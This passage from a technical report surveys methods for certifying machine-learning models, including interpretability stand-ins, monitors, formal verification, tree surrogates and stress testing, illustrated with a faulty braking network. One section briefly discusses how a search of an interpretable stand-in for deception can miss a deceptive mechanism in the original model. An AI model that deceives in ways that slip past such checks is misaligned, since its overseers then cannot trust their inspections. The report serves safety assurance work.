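With eight directions, the simplified network failed on some brackets 11 and 12 levels deep that the original got right. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and that these often sufficed for familiar sequences. The original also used finer differences between depths to handle unfamiliar sequences. Those differences accounted for little of the variation in the training data, so the simplification discarded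 them.

The second task was to predict the next character of code. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on Java functions nested at most three levels deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer. Among the characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions matched its predictions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005).

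The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. One head seems to copy text from earlier in the function, and simplifying it to 16 directions out of 64 reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because the nearby characters are usually enough to predict them.

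No gap was visible on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because brackets in real code come with other clues. In an experiment on turning instructions into commands, the simplified versions matched the original equally well when the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations, but slightly less well on longer sequences. A certifier therefore can't assume that a good match on one kind of unfamiliar input will hold on another. The clearest example is the version with attention to one position, which matched the original closely on new arrangements but, on deeper nesting, made the original look better than it was.

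Friedman and colleagues think that including unfamiliar data when fitting a simplification might reduce some gaps, but the simplification could still drop features that the network represents only weakly. They simplified one component at a time and say that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger discrepancies. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have yet to adequately test cross-layer transcoders, a newer kind of stand-in, on data unlike their training data.

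### The proxy-fidelity problem

Two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods, so a stand-in and the original may each contain mechanisms that the other lacks. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy-fidelity problem. In their example, researchers search a stand-in for deception. Finding no deceptive mechanism there doesn't show that the original has none.

An examiner could be falsely reassured about the braking network in the same way. Suppose its maker trains transcoders on ordinary driving, and none of their features responds to the fault flag. The examiner could trace every path through the replacement model and correctly report that nothing in it stops the car from braking when the flag is on, even though the original network might still fail to brake. Finding a harmful mechanism would be more informative, because she could check it by switching the flag on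 in the original network and seeing whether it brakes.

The survey suggests two ways to make progress. The first is the interchange intervention, which checks a simple description of a network against the network itself. A tester runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations that supposedly represent one concept from the first run into the second, and sees whether the output changes as the description predicts. For example, she might copy the activations for "time to collision" from a run where a collision is 1 second away into a run where it is 5 seconds away. If the network now brakes, those activations probably carry the time to collision. Developers could also train stand-ins to pass such tests.

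The second suggestion is to develop a theory that bounds how much the two computations can differ, given how accurately the stand-in reconstructs the original's activations. This is still a research proposal. Such a bound would be more valuable for certification than interchange interventions, which cover only the inputs that someone tries. For example, swapping activations between two runs with the fault flag off shows nothing about what the flag does.

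### Monitoring a landing system's internal features

In May 2026, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford tried to turn this kind of analysis into evidence for aviation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They were responding to EASA's guidance that a system should monitor its internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

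Their network locates four points on a runway in a single image, and other software can calculate the aircraft's position from them. An error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each with 384 activations. A final stage with about 1,500 parameters turns these activations into the four locations. That stage is too small to do much of the computation, so the researchers could concentrate on the patch activations. The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because the errors on some images were very large.

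The researchers broke down the activations with K-SVD, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. It produced 512 directions, which they call atoms, and described each patch with at most eight. These descriptions captured over 90% of the variation in a held-out sample.

They then separated "content" atoms, which should respond to the runway, from "style" atoms, which respond to the look of the picture. The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. An atom that is active equally often in all four sources probably responds to something they share. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

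CV = standard deviation of the four activation rates / their mean

An atom active on 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.14, while one active on 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% has the same mean but a CV of 1.5. The researchers labelled the half of the atoms with the lower CVs as content. They looked at the patches that most strongly activated some of these atoms and saw runway markings, tarmac edges and horizons.

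Next, they estimated how heavily the final stage relied on each atom, based on the atom's effect on that stage and its average activity. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total, which is encouraging. But they also accounted for 80% in a second network whose mean error was 7.4 pixels, so relying on content doesn't guarantee accurate locations. The researchers acknowledge that their score can't explain the difference between the two networks.

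Finally, they built a monitor to reject an image if the network hasn't found enough of the features it needs. It calculates the probability that an image is usable:

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active in a summary of the image and 0 if not, and σ converts the total to a probability. An image with no relevant atoms gets a low probability, and each active atom can raise the probability but never lower it. The monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were content atoms.

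To test the monitor, the researchers took two kinds of crops from the same images: some contained the runway, and others left out all four of its corners. The monitor separated them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. This shows that the atoms contain information about whether a runway is in view, which is much easier to detect than fog, a damaged marking or the wrong runway. The result also falls far short of the evidence needed for aviation's strictest targets. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on all 47,472 test images would only have shown an error rate below about 6 in 100,000.

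The monitor would also miss the braking failure. With the fault flag on and an obstacle ahead, every feature the network needs to spot the obstacle could still be active. The failure comes from an additional feature that cancels the order to brake, and an active feature can never lower this monitor's confidence.

Valentin and colleagues list several gaps. An atom that responds to clear skies would count as content if all four image sources show clear skies. They have not removed individual atoms to check what each one does, and they studied only one task and one network design. They say certification would still require someone to specify formally which atoms should be content, analyse what the set of atoms covers, and check that the results are stable when the network is retrained.

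### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of interpreting a finished network, developers can build one whose internal quantities have names from the start. A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, first converts the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and then makes its decision from those scores:

input x → concept scores c → output y

Developers train it on examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. In the original design, the second step is a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

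The chosen concepts may leave out information the task needs, which makes the model less accurate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add an unlabelled side channel for the missing information. Training has to keep the model from sending everything through this channel, for example by penalising the model when the channel carries information about the named concepts.

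A named concept can also encode information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. A reader could still see from the model's arithmetic how much the score affected the output, but would misunderstand what the score meant.

Leakage could hide the braking failure. Suppose the carmaker builds a bottleneck with one concept, "collision imminent", and one readable rule, "brake if a collision is imminent". If the first step sets the concept score to 0 whenever the fault flag is on, the car never brakes while the flag is on. The score would still agree with its label in 999,990 cases out of a million. A certifier who read only the rule would see nothing wrong with it and approve the system. To find the failure, she would also have to examine the first step, which is usually an ordinary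 neural network.

Concept bottlenecks have recently become much larger. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 labelled concepts. It splits the score for each possible next word exactly:

score = sum of the contributions of all concepts + residual

The residual is the part that no concept accounts for, and it is shown explicitly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately.

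Steerling-8B also avoids one problem with feature rankings. Its training included texts with missing words, so deleting a word to see how the output changes produces a familiar kind of input rather than an impossible one. But Madsen and colleagues use "inherently interpretable" to mean only that certain questions about an output have guaranteed answers. They do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

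### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the whole computation easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of the connections) to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, which left about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

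They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing too much performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks needed only nine connections. Removing just the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the network depended on it.

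The most useful result for a certifier comes from a model that had to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Its circuit detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over all the text so far, and wrote two closing brackets if the average was high enough. In a simplified version of the circuit, a nested list with two opening brackets among 8 symbols gives an average of 0.25, and a simple list of the same length gives 0.125. If the nested list grows to 40 symbols, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short simple list.

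The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list twice. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Reading the mechanism led the researchers to unusual inputs that make the model fail, which is what a certifier hopes to get from an explanation.

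However, the method for finding circuits can miss connections that matter only in rare conditions because, like the pruning of a surrogate tree, it removes whatever contributes little to average performance. In a weight-sparse braking network, it would probably remove the fault flag's connection. The certifier would then have to search the whole network for that connection, and the OpenAI researchers took about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely.

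Later work makes such a search a little more realistic. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Weight-sparse models are also still small. Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues described that as a continuing challenge a year later. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The OpenAI group has also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and suggests that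 a sparse model of one narrow but important behaviour could support a safety case. The sparse model would be a stand-in for the deployed one, so the applicant would again have to show that the two work the same way.

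## Proving what a readable model does over its whole input range

A reviewer who reads a model can overlook a dangerous line or a dangerous combination of harmless ones. But if the model consists of rules or curves, software can often work out what it does for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has recorded. The result is a proof, so it doesn't depend on how many cases anyone tested. People still have to decide what to prove, and a proof about a surrogate doesn't automatically cover the black box it imitates.

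### Maximum deviation

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose comparing a new model with a reference model, which is one that people already accept as safe. Software looks for the input on which the two differ most. The size of that difference is the maximum deviation:

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

Here f is the new model and f₀ is the reference model. D measures how far apart their outputs are, for example by the difference between their predicted probabilities. C is the certification set, which contains every input the model might conceivably receive.

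The certification set should include inputs that are very unlikely but possible, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. It can also go beyond the training data. Developers who trained a model on men, for example, can include women to see how badly it might behave with them.

The reference model might be a small model that experts have checked, a formula that an industry has used for decades (such as a credit score), or an earlier version that a regulator has approved. The FDA lets the makers of some medical devices show that a revised version is substantially equivalent to an approved one, and a small maximum deviation would support that claim. Nobody can write a simple reference model for all of driving, but Wei and colleagues suggest that one could work in a specific situation, such as when there is an obstacle ahead and the car should stop or turn.

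Fidelity scores average over cases, so they depend on how often each case occurs:

average deviation = Σ p(x) × D(f(x), f₀(x))

The formula for the maximum doesn't include the probability p(x), so every input in the certification set counts fully, however rare it is, and inputs outside the set don't count. If the braking model's fault flag came on in only 1 case in a billion, the model's average deviation from the rule "brake if a collision is under 2 seconds away" would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, but the maximum would still be 1.

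Wei and colleagues chose the maximum because harmful outputs often come from situations that the data did not cover. But a single bizarre input can determine the result, so the measure may be more conservative than necessary.

### Checking every pair of leaves

The maximum deviation between two decision trees is easy to calculate exactly. Each leaf gives a single output for a whole region of inputs, so software only has to find the pairs of leaves, one from each tree, whose regions overlap within the certification set, and compare their outputs. Two trees with eight leaves each need at most 64 comparisons, even if the inputs can take infinitely many values.

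The braking model can be written as a tree with three leaves. It checks whether a collision is under 2 seconds away and, if so, whether the fault flag is on. The reference tree checks only the first condition, so it has two leaves. Taking one leaf from each tree gives six pairs. In three of them, no input can reach both leaves, because the collision would have to be both under 2 seconds away and not. In the other three, some inputs reach both leaves.

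| Model's leaf | Reference model's leaf | Model's output | Reference output | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 2 seconds, flag off | under 2 seconds | 1 (brake) | 1 (brake) | 0 |
| under 2 seconds, flag on | under 2 seconds | 0 (do not brake) | 1 (brake) | **1** |
| 2 seconds or more | 2 seconds or more | 0 (do not brake) | 0 (do not brake) | 0 |

The second row shows the failure. The calculation used no driving data, so it didn't matter that the flag was rare. The calculation also gives the certifier the conditions in which the models disagree, which are more useful to her than the number 1.

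This method needs the leaves of the model that makes the decisions, so the certifier can't use it if the braking function is inside a neural network, which has no leaves. A surrogate tree fitted to ordinary driving wouldn't help, because it would probably be identical to the reference tree and so have a maximum deviation of 0.

### Additive models

An additive model with ten five-step curves has nearly 10 million combinations of steps, but software doesn't need to check them one by one. Each curve depends on a different feature, so the highest possible total is the sum of the curves' highest points:

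max Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σ max fⱼ(xⱼ)

The lowest total is the sum of the lowest points. Finding both means looking at just 50 steps.

Suppose a model of patients' risk of dying adds three curves to a baseline of −2.2 on the log-odds scale, or a risk of about 10%. If the curves peak at 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, the highest total is 0.8, or a risk of 69%. If their lowest points are −0.5, −0.3 and −1.2, the lowest total is −4.2, or 1.5%. Compared with a reference model that always predicts 10%, the maximum deviation is 59 percentage points. The calculation also shows what kind of patient would get the 69% prediction, and a doctor can say whether it makes sense.

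If the reference model is a tree, software repeats the calculation inside each leaf, using only the parts of the curves that apply there. For example, the points-based version of the braking model brakes only if its total is 1. In the reference leaf for imminent collisions, the fault flag can lower the total to 1 − 1 = 0, so the model can fail to brake where the reference model always brakes.

This shortcut assumes that every value of one feature can occur with every value of the others. If some combinations are impossible, the result may describe a patient who can't exist, but it is still a valid upper limit. The shortcut fails if the model has terms for pairs of features, because two terms that share a feature may peak at different values of it. Wei and colleagues left such terms out of their additive models.

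### Random forests and boosted trees

Random forests and boosted models like XGBoost are tree ensembles. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so software has to consider combinations of overlapping leaves, one from each tree. There can be too many combinations to list, so Wei and colleagues calculate bounds on the maximum deviation instead.

Any complete combination of leaves that the search finds gives a lower limit on the maximum deviation, because the model deviates by that much there. Incomplete combinations give the upper limit. Suppose a model adds up the outputs of three trees, and the leaves chosen in the first two contribute a deviation of 0.4. If the worst compatible leaf in the third tree adds 0.3, no input in that region can deviate by more than 0.7. The search can skip the region if it has already found a deviation of 0.8 elsewhere.

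The certifier may not need the exact maximum deviation. If she tolerates a deviation of 0.9, the model passes if the upper limit on the maximum is 0.85 and fails if the lower limit is 0.95. If the limits are 0.6 and 0.95, she can't tell whether it passes. Wei and colleagues stopped each search after two hours. On an income dataset, the upper limit fell as they added trees to a random forest, perhaps because averaging more trees made the output smoother.

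Larger ensembles are still hard to check. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size. Its checks covered only small changes to test cases and took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. Boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than random forests.

### What the largest deviations revealed

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tried the method on an additive model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The reference model was an eight-leaf decision tree. They started with certification sets close to the test cases and widened them until the sets covered every possible input. As the sets grew, the largest deviation came to occur at inputs describing people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759.

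The model's curve for capital losses dips in that range. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip makes little sense, and Wei and colleagues suspect it is an artifact. A reviewer might have spotted it in the plot, but the search found it without anyone knowing where to look.

Wei and colleagues also compared an additive model of mortgage approvals with an eight-leaf tree, using American applications from 2018. The additive model's predictions were furthest above the tree's for applicants who had asked for preapproval but had debt payments above 52% of their income. The tree predicted a low chance of approval for these applicants because of their debts, while the additive model gave a lot of weight to the preapproval request. The researchers think an expert might agree with the tree's prediction.

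The largest deviation in the opposite direction probably counted in the new model's favour. The tree gave a large, mixed group of applicants the same 65.2% chance of approval. The additive model gave a much lower chance to those with incomes of $28,500 or less who wanted to borrow at least the full value of a $120,000 home. That seems sensible and suggests the tree was too crude.

A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which model is wrong. If the faulty braking model were already in use and served as the reference for a repaired version, the maximum deviation would again be 1, because the repaired model would brake when it should and the reference would not.

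The certifier shouldn't stop at the single largest deviation, because a harmless deviation of 0.9 could hide a dangerous one of 0.7 elsewhere. Wei and colleagues also report the extremes for each leaf of the reference tree, which makes it less likely that a dangerous deviation is missed.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Engineers can also check a model against a written rule, without a reference model. They use a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check the rule "brake whenever a collision is under 2 seconds away", they use it to search for an input where a collision is under 2 seconds away and the model doesn't brake. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

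Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked four rules over the whole input range of models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a riverbank or similar drop. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One rule was that a model should not predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 km from such a drop if the shaking is weak.

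An XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy broke all four rules. Testing it on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs took about three minutes and found no violation of the distance rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid test missed the violations because they lay in a region narrower than the gaps between grid points.

The solver's example was a site 2.501 km away, barely past the limit, to which the model gave a 54% chance of sliding. An engineer might not care much about that. The model broke another rule more seriously. It should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres down, but it gave a 91% chance to a site where the groundwater was 5.65 metres down. Maximum deviation distinguishes between these two violations because it measures the largest difference, while a solver that only checks whether a violation exists does not.

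An explainable boosting machine, a readable model with 80.1% accuracy, also broke all four rules. At one site with deep groundwater, its groundwater curve correctly lowered the risk, but the contributions from distance, slope and shaking outweighed it, and the model predicted a total risk of 84%. A reviewer who looked at the curves one at a time could easily have missed this. The model also had terms for pairs of features, and one check took the solver 22 minutes.

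Kumar then forced every curve to move only in the direction that physics suggests. The resulting model obeyed three rules and narrowly broke the groundwater rule, with a predicted risk of 50.3% where the limit was 50%. Its accuracy fell to 67.2%. None of the 33 models in the study combined an accuracy above 80% with full compliance. That is a steep trade-off, although the rules use thresholds chosen for Christchurch, and the violations tended to occur where there were few data. Some of the accuracy may also have been lost because the constraints removed patterns that were real at these sites.

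### A tree that plays Pong

Each decision a controller makes affects the situation it faces next, so proving that it is safe means following the consequences of its actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this for a simplified version of the video game Pong in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

In their version, a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and a paddle at the bottom has to stop it from getting past. The controller receives five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. It then moves the paddle left or right, or leaves it still. The researchers trained a neural network that played perfectly in 50 trials, each lasting the maximum of 250 steps.

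They then copied the network into a decision tree with a method called VIPER:

1. Let the network play, and record the situations that arise and what the network does in each.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the best tree.

The third step matters because the tree makes different mistakes from the network and so gets into different situations. VIPER also picks training examples more often if a mistake there would be costly. The weight for a situation s is:

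weight = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's predicted score from situation s onward. Q(s, a) is the predicted score if the player first takes action a, so its minimum is the predicted score after the worst available action. Ordinary surrogate trees weight each situation only by how often it occurs. On the original Atari Pong, VIPER's weighting helped produce a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes, while a standard imitation method needed 7,967. But VIPER can only weight situations that come up in play.

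For the simplified game, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly in trials. To prove that it would never lose, the researchers relied on the fact that the game repeats. If a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies each time it returns. They used the Z3 solver to check for any starting point in the top half from which the ball would not return in that time.

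If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The trials had shown no sign of this failure.

The researchers fixed the problem in two ways. They added a question at the top of the tree so that the tree took a safer action in the troublesome situations. Separately, they left the original tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. They ran the solver again on each version and proved that neither could lose. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

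The longer paddle shows that the proof covers the controller and its surroundings together. A carmaker could similarly make an unsafe decision tree for braking safe by fitting better brakes, but the certificate would then have to require those brakes.

In the case that the solver found, the tree missed the ball but the original network did not. Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether the network failed in any other case. Their proofs make the repaired tree a good candidate to replace the network, but do not show whether the network is safe.

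### Longer proofs for controllers

Bastani and colleagues also trained a tree with three nodes to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up, but only for the first ten steps and in a simplified, linear version of the physics.

Ten steps turned out to be too few. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used VIPER to make 21 new trees for a similar balancing task and checked them over 200 steps. They could not prove any of the trees safe, and they found failures in 20 of them by simulation. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from 12 of 100 million random starting points. A test of 1,000 random starts would have had about a 0.01% chance of including one of those.

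Their software starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds so that the tree takes the same action throughout each piece, calculates where each piece can move in one step, and repeats the process. The calculated boxes are slightly too big, so that they include every state the system could reach. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If one does, the controller may still be safe, because the system may never reach that part of the box. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) relies on the same kind of overestimate, because exact calculation is generally impossible when the system moves continuously.

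König and colleagues also use the failures to improve the tree. They trace each failure back to earlier states and start half of the new training runs there. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts turned an unsafe tree into one that provably reached the top within 200 steps, compared with 46 when the same procedure was run without the traced failures. On the balancing task, the average length of the proofs rose from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but none reached 200, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. Both tasks are small, with two and four state variables, and the work grows with each added variable and with the size of the tree.

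### When a proof about a surrogate covers the black box

An applicant who wants to keep the black box might prove that a surrogate is safe and argue that the black box is therefore safe too. This argument holds under two conditions. Let b be the black box and g the surrogate, and suppose that b's output must never exceed a limit.

1. The two models never differ by more than e, so b(x) ≤ g(x) + e for every x in the certification set.
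2. The surrogate stays at least e inside the limit, so g(x) ≤ limit − e for every x in the certification set.

Combining them gives:

b(x) ≤ g(x) + e ≤ (limit − e) + e = limit

Suppose a cruise control system must never accelerate the car at more than 3 metres per second squared, and the surrogate tree's highest output is 2.6. Let e be the most that the black box's output can differ from the tree's on any input. If e is 0.3, the black box can't exceed 2.9, so it stays within the limit. If e is 0.5, it might reach 3.1, and the proof fails.

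Wei and colleagues give a similar result for maximum deviation:

max D(b, f₀) ≤ max D(b, g) + max D(g, f₀)

The last term is easy to calculate if the surrogate and the reference model are both trees. The term before it is e, and according to the paper, no known explanation method guarantees a limit on e.

With yes-or-no outputs there is no margin, because two models differ by either 0 or 1 on any input. The argument therefore works only if e is 0, meaning the surrogate matches the black box on every input. For the braking tree without the fault flag, e is 1, so the proof that the tree is safe doesn't carry over to the network.

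### Why e is hard to bound

A fidelity score is an average, so it can't bound the largest difference. Testing more inputs can't bound it either, because the largest difference in a sample shows only that e is at least that large. To rule out a larger difference between the tested points, the certifier would need to know how fast the black box's output can change, but the braking model's output jumps from 1 to 0 when the flag comes on.

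Even smooth models are hard to search if they have many features. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the largest value a search finds and the true maximum. If both models consist of a few known pieces and change at a limited rate within each, the bound shrinks in proportion to q^(−1/(d + 2)), where q is the number of inputs tried and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many tries with two features and about 4 million times as many with 20. The guarantee can be much weaker for a black box because its pieces are unknown.

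If the certifier has the network's weights, she can use tools that prove properties of neural networks directly. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that these tools handled one model at a time, and that researchers had mostly tested them on small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. But finding e requires comparing two models over the whole certification set, which may be no easier than checking the black box itself. Wei and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates to limit a high percentile of the error instead of the average. That would be an improvement, but a limit that holds for 99.9% of cases could still leave out every case with the fault flag on.

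A few methods guarantee that the readable model matches the original. The exact trees that Vidal and colleagues built from random forests have an e of 0 everywhere, so any proof about such a tree also covers its forest. *PINE* (2026) shrinks boosted tree ensembles and guarantees that the smaller model makes the same predictions, but only in a region that resembles the existing data. A proof about the smaller model would carry over within that region. A car could easily fall outside it when a fault flag that almost never comes on is on.

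Controllers have a further difficulty, because one different action can lead to a different series of situations. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the neural networks that steer a team of simulated drones into decision trees. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A model checker, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, put the probability of a collision at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The researchers then derived a worst-case limit for the networks:

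collision probability for networks ≤ collision probability for trees + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps in a flight and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. With 200 steps and an ε of 2.1%, the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. Lowering the limit to 1% would require an ε of at most 0.0035%, or a fidelity of at least 99.9965%.

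Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated 10,000 flights with the original networks and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the networks behave like the trees in ordinary flights. Even the figure for the trees depends partly on estimates from simulation and assumes that the drones start in random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that drones that start close together could be less safe.

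### What a proof leaves open

The proof depends on which inputs the certification set includes. If the applicant leaves out "fault flag on", the pair of leaves that exposes the braking failure drops out of the table, and the maximum deviation falls from 1 to 0. The calculation would be correct, but the car would still fail to brake. The certifier should therefore compare the certification set with the operating conditions and ask about anything missing.

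An input set that is too wide causes false alarms. Some extreme cases in the income study included female husbands, which are impossible if husbands are male by definition. Wei and colleagues want future methods to exclude impossible inputs but keep improbable ones.

The reference model can also be wrong. If a car on ice should brake 2.5 seconds before a collision, but both the new model and the reference wait until 2 seconds, the maximum deviation is 0. An applicant could choose a reference model that shares the new model's faults. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend clearly recording where the reference model came from. Written rules have the same weakness, since a solver can only find violations of the rules it is given.

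Proofs about controllers also depend on a model of the physical world. The Pong proof assumes that there is no friction and that the ball's vertical speed never falls below a set minimum. A proof that a braking controller always stops the car in time might assume dry roads and brakes that respond instantly. If the real brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, the car travels another 7.5 metres at 30 metres per second and could hit an obstacle, even though the controller behaved exactly as proved. The certifier needs measurements from real cars to check those assumptions.

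## Searching for failures in unusual conditions

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, a certifier can still search for its failures. She can deliberately create rare conditions, use software to find inputs that make the model fail, and sort the failures into groups that people can understand. No such search is guaranteed to find every failure, so she may also restrict the model to cases where she has reason to trust it.

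### Setting rare conditions on purpose

The search starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, such as a faulty sensor, an icy road or both at once. Testers then create those conditions instead of waiting for them. For the braking model, they could turn the fault flag on in half of the tests and keep the usual mix of times to collision. The model would then fail in 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the tests, or 1 in 20, instead of 1 in 100,000. A set of 59 tests would have a 95% chance of including a failure, while random testing would need about 300,000 tests for the same chance.

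The failure rate of 1 in 20 applies only to these tests, where the flag is on 5,000 times as often as in normal driving. The certifier has to divide by 5,000 to get back to the rate on the road, 1 in 100,000. The accuracy of that correction depends on her estimate of how often the flag comes on in normal driving. If sensors turned out to fail in 1 case in 1,000, the car would fail ten times as often as she had calculated.

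If nobody lists the flag, it comes on in the tests as rarely as it does on the road, and the tests are no better than random sampling at finding the failure. A test rig may even hold every unlisted input at its normal value, and then the flag never comes on and no number of tests would reveal the failure.

An easy precaution is to list every input the model receives and try each of its settings, even where nobody has thought of a hazard. This would catch the fault flag. It also works for many pairs of conditions, because a single test of a model with 200 yes-or-no inputs tries one combination of settings for each of the 19,900 pairs of inputs. It can't cover every combination of 20 inputs, and it can't reveal a hazard such as ice if the model has no input for the road surface.

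### Searching for disagreements

A surrogate can help here even if it is wrong, because it records what the applicant believes the model does. Software can search for the inputs on which the surrogate and the black box differ most. This search only tries inputs, so it may miss the largest difference, whereas for readable models the maximum deviation can be calculated exactly.

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) describe one way to search for these failures. Their software picks starting points at random, tries several inputs around each, and keeps the half where the explanation matched the model worst. It then tries more inputs around those and halves them again, until one starting point is left or the match falls below a set limit.

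Searching for failures works best if the match between the surrogate and the network gets gradually worse on the way to a failure. Suppose the car fails to brake only when three separate fault flags are on, and each flag lowers the network's internal score a little. Turning on one flag doesn't change the decision to brake, but the lower score shows that the search is getting closer to a failure. A certifier should therefore ask for the score as well as the decision.

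Each disagreement is a lead for an engineer to investigate. The network may be wrong, as in the ten braking failures per million. The surrogate may be too crude, or the input may be impossible. If the surrogate has the same fault as the network, the search will not find it.

### Stress-testing aircraft collision avoidance

Some failures result from a series of events rather than a single bad input. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for such failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran the prototypes as black boxes inside a flight simulator and looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

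A reinforcement-learning program controlled the random events in the simulator, mainly how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It tried to maximise this score:

score = (R if there is a near-collision, otherwise −closest distance) + Σ log(probability of each step)

R is a fixed reward. The program uses the closest distance to judge whether it is getting nearer to a collision. The last term penalises unlikely events. A path that needs one manoeuvre with a probability of 1% loses 4.6 points, and a path that needs two such manoeuvres loses 9.2.

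The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, every aircraft received the same instruction, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

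Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, did not. They ran both systems side by side, rewarding the search program for near-collisions with ACAS X and penalising it for near-collisions with TCAS. From 2,700 starting situations they kept 27,000 paths, of which 28 ended in a near-collision. When they reversed the systems' roles, they found 39 near-collisions. ACAS X was safer overall, but it sometimes warned pilots later than TCAS. Later warnings avoid unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

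Aviation standards bodies accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Random testing is still a poor way to find rare failures in controllers, as König and colleagues showed in 2026 with a balancing task.

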